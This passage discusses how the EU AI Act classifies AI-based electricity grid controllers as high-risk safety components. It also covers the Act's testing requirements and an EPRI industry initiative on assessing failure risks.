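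The infrastructure category covers only safety components. The amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The grid controller would probably qualify because it exists to prevent dangerous overloads, but a model that only chose the cheapest generators might not.

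The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring an estimate of the controller's failure probability. But the provider chooses both, and could use average prediction error as the metric, which would reveal little about outages.

The electricity industry is also developing methods. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, has started an initiative called SAFERai.power with more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM, Microsoft and Nvidia. T&D World lists three planned products: a framework of risk scenarios, failure modes and levels of autonomy; templates in which vendors and utilities document their evidence; and an open-source assessment toolkit. The announcement does not mention failure probabilities, but the templates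 would be a good place to ask for them, along with the number of demands tested, the mix of situations, and how often the safeguards missed the controller's own failures.
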